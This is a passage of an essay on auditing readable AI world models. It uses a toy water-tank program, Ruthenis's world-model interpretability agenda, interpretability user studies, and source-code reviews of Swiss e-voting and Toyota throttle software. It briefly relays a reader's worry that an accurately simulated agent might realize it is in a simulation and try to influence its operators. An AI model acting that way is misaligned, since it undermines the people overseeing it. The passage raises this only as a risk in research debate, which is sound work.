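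Most pairs are not like this. Two rules can affect each other directly only if one changes something that the other uses or changes, and a simple tool can list those pairs from the text. Engineers can also keep the list short by dividing the 1,000 rules into modules that exchange only a few quantities. With 20 modules of 50 rules, the reader has 24,500 pairs of rules within modules and 190 pairs of modules to consider, about a twentieth of the original number. Rules in different modules can still affect each other through a chain of other rules.

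Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, doubted that a program with the scope of a human mind could have such clean divisions. He estimated that the program would contain about three million items, which makes 4.5 trillion pairs. More than two million of the items are memories, a number he got by assuming that a person sleeps a third of the time, learns something new every waking minute for 70 years, and forgets nine tenths of what they learn. He acknowledges that the estimate is very rough.

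Manufacturers can test a computer disk by sampling, despite its huge size, because its parts are largely independent. In a program, the number of ways that one state can lead to another grows explosively, and in a mind almost any belief may bear on any other, so an error in one place can spread. Cherniak considered modules a good but limited strategy. He concluded that even if Martians gave us the correct program for the human mind, we might not be able to show that it was correct.

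He was also pessimistic about formal proof, partly because the proofs one expert knew of covered programs of under 500 lines. The proof of the seL4 microkernel has since covered a far larger program. But that proof depends on a formal specification, and nobody has written one for a mind.

### Would a learned model have interfaces?

Nobody designs the parts of a neural network's world model, so they may not have the clean interfaces that engineers rely on. Thane Ruthenis, who later proposed the plan for a vast symbolic world model, argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that training will produce interfaces anyway. When two complicated systems work together, Ruthenis expects them to exchange compressed messages in a stable format. Many parts of an advanced agent would have to use its world model, and the facts its planner needed could not be predicted. The entries would therefore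 need a common format, and researchers who worked out that format could read the whole model without deciphering each entry separately.

Ruthenis also reports evidence against this. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then talked about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. The model apparently did not keep its facts about Rome in one place. Ruthenis suspects this is partly because researchers have failed to find the shared structure and partly because it develops only in more capable systems. The models in those experiments were far weaker than today's, so the results don't rule out the second explanation.

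Even if Ruthenis is right that the entries share a format, they may still interact often. Part of Ruthenis's own case for a single shared model is that everything is connected. If an AI system argues with someone while playing chess against them, the argument may distract the opponent, and the opponent's moves may reveal how they think, so the system has to use what it knows about chess and conversation together. The stronger this case for a shared model is, the more pairs of entries matter, so the whole model may be hard to predict even if each entry is easy to read.

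Developers have more control when an AI system writes its model as code. They can require the code to be split into modules and limit which variables each rule may use. But these restrictions may make the model less accurate if important connections in the world cross the boundaries between modules.

### Replacing every name

A reader can also misunderstand a single rule. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for naming pieces of code after what they hoped the code would do, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts his complaint that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced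 that it implements some part of understanding. According to Paine's 2009 summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes.

Some programs of the time stored knowledge as links between words. In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky discusses one of McDermott's examples, an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. Replacing all three names with meaningless labels gives G1071(G1072, G1073), which could just as well be about hamburgers. The program contained nothing about happiness except the word, so everything a reader seemed to learn from the link came from knowing English.

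The tank function does better on the same test:

```python
def g1(g2, g3):
    g4 = 0
    if g3:
        g4 = g4 + 7
    if g2 > 80:
        g4 = g4 - 10
    return g2 + g4
```

The renaming leaves the arithmetic and the proof about 87 intact, but a reader can no longer tell that the function is about water. It might describe a savings account, with deposits of 7 and a bank that takes 10 whenever the balance is above 80. From the structure alone, a reader can answer questions about the numbers, but can't tell whether 87 is dangerous or whether the rules match anything real.

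A larger structure may reveal more about its subject. For example, a reader could probably match an unlabeled street network to a map if the network had enough streets and junctions, because few cities would share the same pattern. This might help with some parts of a huge unlabeled model like the one Byrnes imagines, but only where people already have something to match them to.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* extends McDermott's warning to the names of tests. When programs outscored people on tests like the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that AI had surpassed humans at understanding language. The tests measured only a narrow version of that ability, and programs could sometimes do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. An auditor could make the same mistake with a function called `is_safe` that only checks whether the water is below 90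 litres.

### What ties a variable to the world

If a variable's name doesn't determine what it stands for, something else must. Yudkowsky says that experience connects human beliefs to perception and action. Someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log can recognize another beaver whatever people call it, but someone who has only memorized facts about "beavers" may not recognize one.

In the tank's program, `level` stands for the amount of water because a sensor supplies its value and the planner uses it to operate a pump that fills the same tank. If an engineer moves the sensor to a different tank, `level` will track the water there, even though the program text is the same. An auditor therefore has to inspect the sensor as well as the text.

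Even with the sensor in place, the variable could stand for either the amount of water in the tank or the sensor's reading. The two agree as long as the sensor works. If its float gets stuck at 60, a model can predict every later reading by returning 60 while the tank fills up. The limit of 90 litres applies to the water, but data from a working sensor can't show whether a learned variable follows the water or the reading.

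A wrong name can also mislead a reader when every prediction so far has been right. Suppose a language model uses recorded water levels to write a program that simulates a tank. The tank loses 10 litres whenever the level is above 80, and this loss is named `evaporation` in the program, although the water actually leaves through a drain. The program passes every test against the records, but a reader who relies on the name will wrongly expect a lid on the tank to stop the loss.

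Researchers can check what a variable stands for by measuring it and by changing it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* did both for two neural world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. It used linear probes, formulas that multiply a network's internal numbers by fixed weights and add up the results. Probes fitted to known object positions and scores recovered those quantities from the internal numbers, and more flexible formulas did only slightly better. When the researchers shifted the internal numbers in the directions the probes had identified, the models' predictions changed with them.

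Those games have few objects, and the researchers knew which quantities to look for. They couldn't have fitted a probe to a concept nobody had thought of. But an auditor can apply the same two checks to a variable that already has a name. Comparing `level` with a dipstick reading shows whether it tracks the actual water level, and raising its value by hand shows whether the model's predictions depend on it in the expected way.

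### One model, two planners

Suppose the names are accurate and the reader understands how all the rules interact. The tank model still doesn't determine how anyone will use it. This planner looks two steps ahead:

```python
def choose(level):
    plans = [(True, True), (True, False),
             (False, True), (False, False)]
    def result(plan):
        first = next_level(level, plan[0])
        return next_level(first, plan[1])
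    return max(plans, key=result)[0]
```

Like the three-step planner described earlier, this one picks the plan that ends with the most water, carries out only its first action and then plans again. Changing `max` to `min` makes it pick the plan that ends with the least water, while the world model stays the same.

The results can be surprising. The table shows them for a tank that starts at 80 litres, and includes planners that look only one step ahead.

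| Goal | Steps ahead | Level after each of the next five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most water | 1 | 87, 84, 81, 78, 85 |
| Most water | 2 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Least water | 1 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Least water | 2 | 87, 84, 81, 71, 71 |

The drain opens only above 80 litres, so the level stays at 80 while the pump is off. The two-step planner whose goal is to minimize water turns the pump on, because this opens the drain in the next step. When the level reaches 81, it turns the pump off, and the drain lowers the level to 71.

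The two-step planner with the opposite goal never pumps. If it pumped at once, the drain would open before the end of its plan, so its best plan is to wait one step and then pump, which would end at 87 litres. It waits, plans again from 80 litres and gets the same plan, so it waits again.

In the second and third rows, planners with opposite goals behave identically, so watching these five steps would not reveal the goal. Someone who can read the planner will find the word `max` or `min`, but still has to work through the plans to learn what the pump will do. A neural network planner may not contain such a word.

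### Where goals could be specified or found

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that tools for reading and editing an AGI's world model would be enough to align it robustly, even if its plans and values remained unreadable. Like Byrnes, Ruthenis starts from the problem that developers struggle to give an AI system an abstract goal, so they train it toward something easier to measure. For the tank, the easier goal is a particular sensor reading, but people's actual goal concerns the water. If a readable world model has separate entries for the two, a developer can define the goal in terms of the water.

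Ruthenis suggests several ways to use such an entry. Developers could retrain the existing agent to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new agent on top of it or write a new planner by hand. The last two options avoid any unwanted values the first agent had acquired.

A commenter objected that an agent's world model doesn't determine its actions, because two agents with the same concepts and very different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis agreed that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want to maximize paperclips. The proposal is to use the world model as a foundation for an agent that cares about the right concepts.

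The objection therefore shows that reading a world model isn't enough to predict an existing agent, but Ruthenis doesn't need it to be enough. The objection still counts somewhat against retraining the existing agent, since nobody could read its values to check whether the retraining had worked. A new agent trained on the model might also learn a somewhat different goal from the one its developers chose. A hand-written planner avoids both problems if it can be made capable enough, and Ruthenis thinks the search procedure it needs is probably fairly simple.

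The proposal also requires the model to contain the right concept. Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds tend to form the same concepts because the world's structure favors them. But Ruthenis also notes that there are many useful ways to group the same things. One can group people by country or by occupation, for example, and nobody could derive the concept of a mathematician from a list of nationalities. Another commenter argued that a model might contain several concepts that roughly match what people mean, and that its training would determine which ones. Developers would then have to influence how the model learns as well as read the result, so interpretability would not be "all we need".

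Ruthenis concedes that "human values" may be too muddled to appear as a single entry, but has more hope for narrower targets, such as corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) and doing what someone means by an instruction. A third commenter expected entries for objects such as chairs to be easy to find but was pessimistic about entries for abstract concepts. The approach therefore looks strongest for goals like the water level, which people can already define and measure without it.

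It may also be hard to keep the world model separate from planners and goals. A model that predicts what people will do has to work out what they will choose, so it must do some planning itself. Ruthenis accepts that advanced world models may need a general search procedure for this. In the comments on *Research Agenda*, one reader warned that an accurately simulated agent might realize it was in a simulation and try to influence the people running it. Ruthenis considers this one of the main ways the plan could fail, and suggests training on data without agents, such as biology data, when that is enough for the purpose.

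Another reader argued that learning a good world model requires an agent. There is no end to what one could discover, even about wrinkled shirts, and the reader thought only something with goals could decide what is worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could make that decision by choosing the training data. Both of Ruthenis's answers would limit the model to subjects that people had selected in advance.

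A third reader pointed out that someone could connect a powerful world model to a system trained to pursue goals, as companies had done with language models. Ruthenis had no technical safeguard against this and proposed sharing the dangerous details only with people who understand the risk.

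## What an auditor gains from a readable world model

Ruthenis's plan would give people a world model they could study before anyone connected an agent to it. Reading that model, or a small one like the tank function, is enough to answer some of an auditor's questions. For others, it mainly helps the auditor choose the right measurement, run or proof.

| Question | What reading gives | What must come from elsewhere | What may stay unanswered |
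|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model represent this thing? | The variables and rules, and what is missing from them | Measurements that confirm what a variable stands for | Whether something missing matters |
| What does this prediction depend on? | Every input and rule that could affect it | A run, to see which rules applied | Whether the same causes operate in the world |
| Is this belief true? | An exact claim to test | Data from the real system | Conditions nobody has measured |
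| What would the model predict if this changed? | The line to change, and sometimes the answer | A new run, or a proof for a range of changes | Whether the world would respond in the same way |
| What will the agent do? | The predictions its planner will use | The planner, its goal, and runs of the whole agent | Behavior in situations nobody foresaw |
| Is anything hidden? | Special cases and unexplained numbers | Proof, and a check that this text is what runs | Tricks the reader doesn't recognize |

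### Does the model represent this thing?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the tank model accounts for rain. The function's only inputs are the level and the pump setting, and the only line that adds water applies when the pump is on, so no prediction can depend on rain. In a model with thousands of rules, a tester would struggle to show that rain has no effect, because a rule about rain might apply only in circumstances the tester never tried.

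An auditor can show that a variable is missing more easily than that a concept is. A model learned from data might have a variable called `inflow` that rises on wet days, so it would partly account for rain without containing the word "rain". Variables can also be misnamed, such as `evaporation` for the drain, so the auditor has to compare them with measurements. Whether an omission matters depends on the tank's surroundings, since rain is irrelevant if the tank has a lid.

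### What does this prediction depend on?

The model predicts 77 litres from a starting level of 70 with the pump on. A reader can see that the drain played no part, because it removes water only when the level is above 80. The prediction would be the same if the drain removed a different amount or had any other threshold of 70 or more. Someone who saw only the prediction couldn't know this.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article on computerized decisions, considers source text a very limited guide to what a program will do, but also explains how reading it makes testing more useful. If a program treats two similar inputs very differently, a test alone doesn't reveal why. An auditor with the text can check whether the programmer wrote a special case for one of them or the rule is sensitive to small changes. And if the text shows that a program treats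 a whole class of inputs in the same way, testing one of them is enough.

The tank function has four cases, because the level is either at most 80 or above it, and the pump is either on or off. In these cases the level changes by +7, 0, −3 or −10, so four runs, one per case, are enough to check the function's arithmetic. Checking the real tank would take more than four measurements, because an auditor cannot tell from the text whether the real drain opens at 80.

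### Is this belief true?

Suppose the real drain is partly blocked and removes 5 litres per step instead of 10. The model's text is as clear as before. The proof that the level never exceeds 87 is also still correct, because it is a proof about the function. With the pump always on, the model and the tank agree for twelve steps and then separate:

| Step | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
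| Level in the model | 84 | 81 | 78 | 85 | 82 |
| Level in the tank | 84 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 92 |

The water passes the limit of 90 at step 16 and keeps rising by 2 litres per step. The auditor could not have foreseen this by reading the text. The first sign of trouble comes at step 13, when the tank holds 5 litres more than the model predicts.

The text can still help the auditor find the fault in time. The proof works only if the open drain removes at least as much water as the pump adds, so the auditor only needs to confirm that the drain removes at least 7 litres, not exactly 10. To check this, the auditor can fill the tank to 85 litres, leave the pump off for one step and measure the level. The model predicts 75 litres, but the tank will hold 80.

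Correcting the model then means changing one number. This makes the model accurate but doesn't make the tank safe. The corrected model predicts the overflow at step 16, and the proof no longer holds. The measurement may also go out of date, because a drain that removes 10 litres today could be blocked by next spring.

A neural network trained on this tank's readings, including enough above 80 litres, would probably predict a level of about 86 for step 13. That prediction would be correct, unlike the readable model's, even though nobody could find the drain in the network's weights.

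### Do people catch a clear model's mistakes?

Unlike the tank's auditor, people who use a model to make decisions may not be looking for errors, and seeing how the model works doesn't necessarily help them notice one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results. Some had a formula with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded price, so differences in people's answers came from how the model was presented.

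In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who could see the two-feature formula came closest. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so they could work it out roughly in their heads. But these people followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature formula with hidden weights, even though following the model more closely would have improved their estimates.

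The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula didn't account for this odd combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The effect was less clear for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and visible weights no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, visible weights again made people worse at correcting mistakes, except when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

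Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The participants were not experts, and the experiments covered only one type of model and one task, so the effect may not apply to professional auditors. The researchers themselves benefited from reading the model. They saw from its weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to design the apartments it got wrong.

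An auditor's position is more like the researchers' than the participants'. The researchers studied the model in advance and looked for inputs that would make it fail, whereas participants judged one apartment at a time. Auditors who must judge single predictions could write down their own estimate first, or use software that flags unusual cases.

### What would the model predict if this changed?

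An auditor can tell directly from the bathroom weight that if an apartment gains a bathroom and nothing else changes, the predicted price rises by $350,000. But an owner who adds a third bathroom to a one-bedroom apartment shouldn't expect to sell it for $350,000 more. The weight determines only the model's prediction, so finding out what a buyer would pay requires evidence from the housing market.

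A reader can sometimes work out what the model will predict for a whole range of changes at once, without a separate set of runs for each. Suppose an engineer wants to install a stronger pump in the tank. If the pump adds no more than 10 litres per step, the drain in the model can keep up with it, so the level never exceeds 80 plus the amount the pump adds. The maximum is 88 for a pump that adds 8 litres and exactly 90 for one that adds 10.

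People are less reliable when they work out single cases by hand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to calculate a model's prediction for a given input, and to work out how a small change to the input would affect a prediction they already knew. Researchers usually consider the types of model tested interpretable, but people's accuracy fell as the number of operations increased. An auditor would do better to use the text to decide what to change, and let a computer calculate the result.

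### What will the agent do?

To predict an agent's actions, the auditor needs its planner and goal as well as its world model. With all three, the auditor can run a copy of the agent in the situations that matter most.

To explain a past action, an auditor needs the exact version of the model that the agent used. Agents like Wu's rewrite their world models as they learn, so the file an auditor reads on Friday may differ from the one the agent used on Monday. *Accountable Algorithms* describes the same problem in systems that update their rules after every decision, where any disclosed rule is immediately out of date. It also points out that many programs use the time of day to start a sequence of random numbers, so nobody can reproduce their output without knowing that time. Developers can avoid both problems by saving each version of the model, along with the state and random starting value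 used for each action.

### Is anything hidden?

Audits of source text have had mixed results. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source text is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a system makes fair decisions.

*Accountable Algorithms* cites Heartbleed to show that making code public isn't sufficient. Heartbleed was a serious flaw in security software that much of the internet relied on. It was a common programming mistake in public code, but it went unnoticed for two years. Commercial tools designed to find this type of mistake missed it because its form was slightly unusual. boyd (2016), in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, adds that everyone agreed on what the software should do, and many businesses had good reason to make sure it did.

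Kroll and colleagues also point out that the source text of a machine learning system may contain the training method but not the rule the system learned from data. This objection doesn't apply to a symbolic world model, because the learned rules are in its text.

A reader can also have the right text and still not know whether it produced a particular decision. Officials could publish a fair lottery program, then rerun it until their friends won. *Accountable Algorithms* therefore recommends designing systems that can prove how they reached their decisions. An agency could use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, to fix its rule before it knows who will apply. It could later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had applied that rule to a particular person, without revealing the rule. Disclosing the rule may therefore not be necessary.

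Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that such tools cannot guarantee fair outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie outside the code. For example, a hiring program might wrongly rate women as poor candidates because it measures success by physical strength when the job depends more on dexterity. A proof that the employer applied the same rule to everyone would not reveal this error. Kim therefore wants auditors to examine the results of decisions as well. The blocked drain is similar, since the error is in how the model relates to the world. *Accountable Algorithms* accepts part of this point, noting that a program can match its specification even when the specification is unlawful or bad policy.

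Disclosure could also expose trade secrets. A law article quoted by Boing Boing (2018) argues that courts in criminal cases can prevent this with protective orders, which let experts read the code but limit what they may do with it. After a draft of the article appeared, the developer of one program used in a criminal case began offering defense experts this kind of access.

Disclosing source code has exposed errors in software used in criminal cases. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, describes a New York program that estimated the likelihood that a defendant's DNA was in a mixed sample. The program dropped useful data in ways that could change the estimate unpredictably. This was discovered only after a court ordered the source code disclosed, and the prosecution then withdrew the evidence. According to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can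 Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021), defense reviews found significant flaws in DNA software in both New York and Illinois, and New York stopped using the software. Cryptographic proofs may be a good alternative to disclosure in new systems, but they could not help defendants facing programs that were not designed to produce them.

Reading the source code also exposed a flaw in Switzerland's online voting system. Swiss Post released the code in February 2019, and in March Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that an insider could change votes without detection. To keep ballots secret, the system shuffled the encrypted votes and produced a mathematical proof that none had changed. The proof could be trusted only if nobody knew a hidden relationship between certain numbers, and the code didn't ensure this. Anyone who knew the relationship could replace votes and still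 produce a proof that passed the check.

Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem, because the system gave the right result whenever its operators were honest. The researchers knew what the proof was supposed to guarantee, so they could look for the conditions the guarantee required. They did not show that anyone had used the flaw to change a vote.

### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle

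It can be harder to determine from source text whether a flaw caused a particular event. In 2010 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA whether electronic throttles could explain reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes how a team examined more than 280,000 lines of code with tools that included a model checker. The team found no path in the software that would open the throttle as drivers had described.

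Toyota's 35 million miles of road tests could not have settled the matter. Drivers of all makes of car reported about one unintended acceleration per 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one case in the tests was about 2.5%.

When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results in 2011, it quoted a NASA engineer who said there was no evidence that faulty electronics had caused large unintended accelerations. NASA was more cautious in the report itself, where it warned that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing can prove that a modern car's software has no errors, and that the absence of proof that the electronics were at fault "does not vindicate the system".

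Experts for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a fatal crash later had access to the code for about 18 months, and Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* presents their findings. The car's main processor ran 24 tasks, and one wrong bit in memory could stop one of them. A task that Barr calls "Task X" calculated the throttle angle and also contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described. In one vehicle test, stopping this task led to 30 seconds of acceleration that no safeguard interrupted.

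NASA had described its access to the design and source text as unrestricted. But according to Barr, NASA never received the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor, and wrongly believed that the main processor's memory had hardware protection against errors. Toyota had also told NASA that the program used at most 41% of a memory area called the stack, but Barr's team calculated 94%.

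Barr concluded that the death of Task X more likely than not caused the crash. He admitted he couldn't identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) reports that an Oklahoma jury blamed the software in 2013.

The same article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine calls Barr's explanation of the crash "not credible". It discusses a safeguard on the monitoring chip that should have returned the throttle to idle about a fifth of a second after the driver pressed or released the brake. In tests from Barr's slides, the driver was already braking when the task stopped, and the safeguard acted only after the driver's foot had fully left the brake. The article's author had not seen Toyota's code, and several carmakers hired the author's company after the review.

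The regulator was not persuaded that the software was at fault either. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016) rejects a request to make Toyota correct software defects in its throttles. In response to another petition, NHTSA found the crashes in question consistent with drivers pressing the accelerator by mistake. *Accountable Algorithms* therefore presents a disputed conclusion as settled when it states in a footnote that Toyota's problem was "traced to software issues".

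Barr's team used the text to identify ways the throttle could fail, but a record from the car would have been much better evidence of what happened in the crash. An auditor of an AI agent should ask for logs as well as source text. The auditor should also check the claims about hardware and other components that the text relies on, because NASA's reviewers could not have corrected their beliefs about the memory by reading the program more carefully.

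### What neural networks also allow

Auditors can do many of the same things with a neural network. If its developers save the weights, the inputs and any random numbers, auditors can rerun a prediction and get the same result, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. They can change an input and see how the prediction changes, or calculate how strongly each weight affects a given prediction. They can use probes to look for particular quantities inside the network, and edit what it has learned. For small networks, they can use tools to prove limits on the output across a range of inputs.

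A well-written symbolic model adds structure that is local, exact and checkable. In the tank function, one line sets how much the drain removes. The auditor can prove from the text that changing this amount from 10 to 5 raises the next level by exactly 5 litres whenever a step starts above 80, and has no effect on any other step.

In a network trained on the same tank, the drain's effect might depend on many weights, each of which also affects other predictions. An engineer could retrain the network to predict a weaker drain and test whether its predictions below 80 litres had changed, but the tests would cover only the levels tried. An edit may also fail to change everything that should change with it, as happened when researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

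Networks also make it harder to show that something is absent. If a probe finds the water level inside a network, that is good evidence that the network represents it, but if the probe fails, the network may still represent the level in a form the probe can't detect. With a complete program, a simple tool can list every variable that could affect a prediction.

Writing a model in symbols doesn't guarantee this kind of structure. According to Barr, Toyota's software had more than 11,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can read or change, and the function that set the throttle angle was too complex to maintain. An engineer who changed one line of such a program would struggle to work out what else the change affected.

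A network may also predict better, as Bai found for robots pushing blocks. An auditor could then use a readable model to check the network and investigate wherever their predictions differ. With the blocked drain, a well-trained network would predict about 86 litres for step 13 and the tank function would predict 81. The difference wouldn't show which was right, but the auditor would know to measure the drain.

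### When reading supports prediction

Reading is most useful when the auditor starts with an exact question, such as whether the level can pass 90. The researchers who studied the Swiss voting system had such a question, but most reviewers of the vacation program never asked whether the cost could be negative. The text must also be complete and be the version that runs, along with any libraries and hardware it relies on.

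The rules also need to interact in few enough ways for a person or a tool to cover every case. Even a long model may meet this condition if its modules are well separated. If people have to calculate predictions by hand, the number of operations must also be small.

To predict an agent's behavior, the auditor needs to know the planner and its goal, unless the answer is the same for every planner, as with the 87-litre limit.

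Predicting the real tank's behavior also requires measuring whatever the prediction depends on, under conditions like those in which the tank will operate. The limit of 87 depends on only three facts: the pump adds at most 7 litres per step, no other water gets in, and the drain removes at least 7 litres in every step that starts above 80. If all three are true, the tank will stay within its limit even if the model is wrong about the exact level at almost every step.
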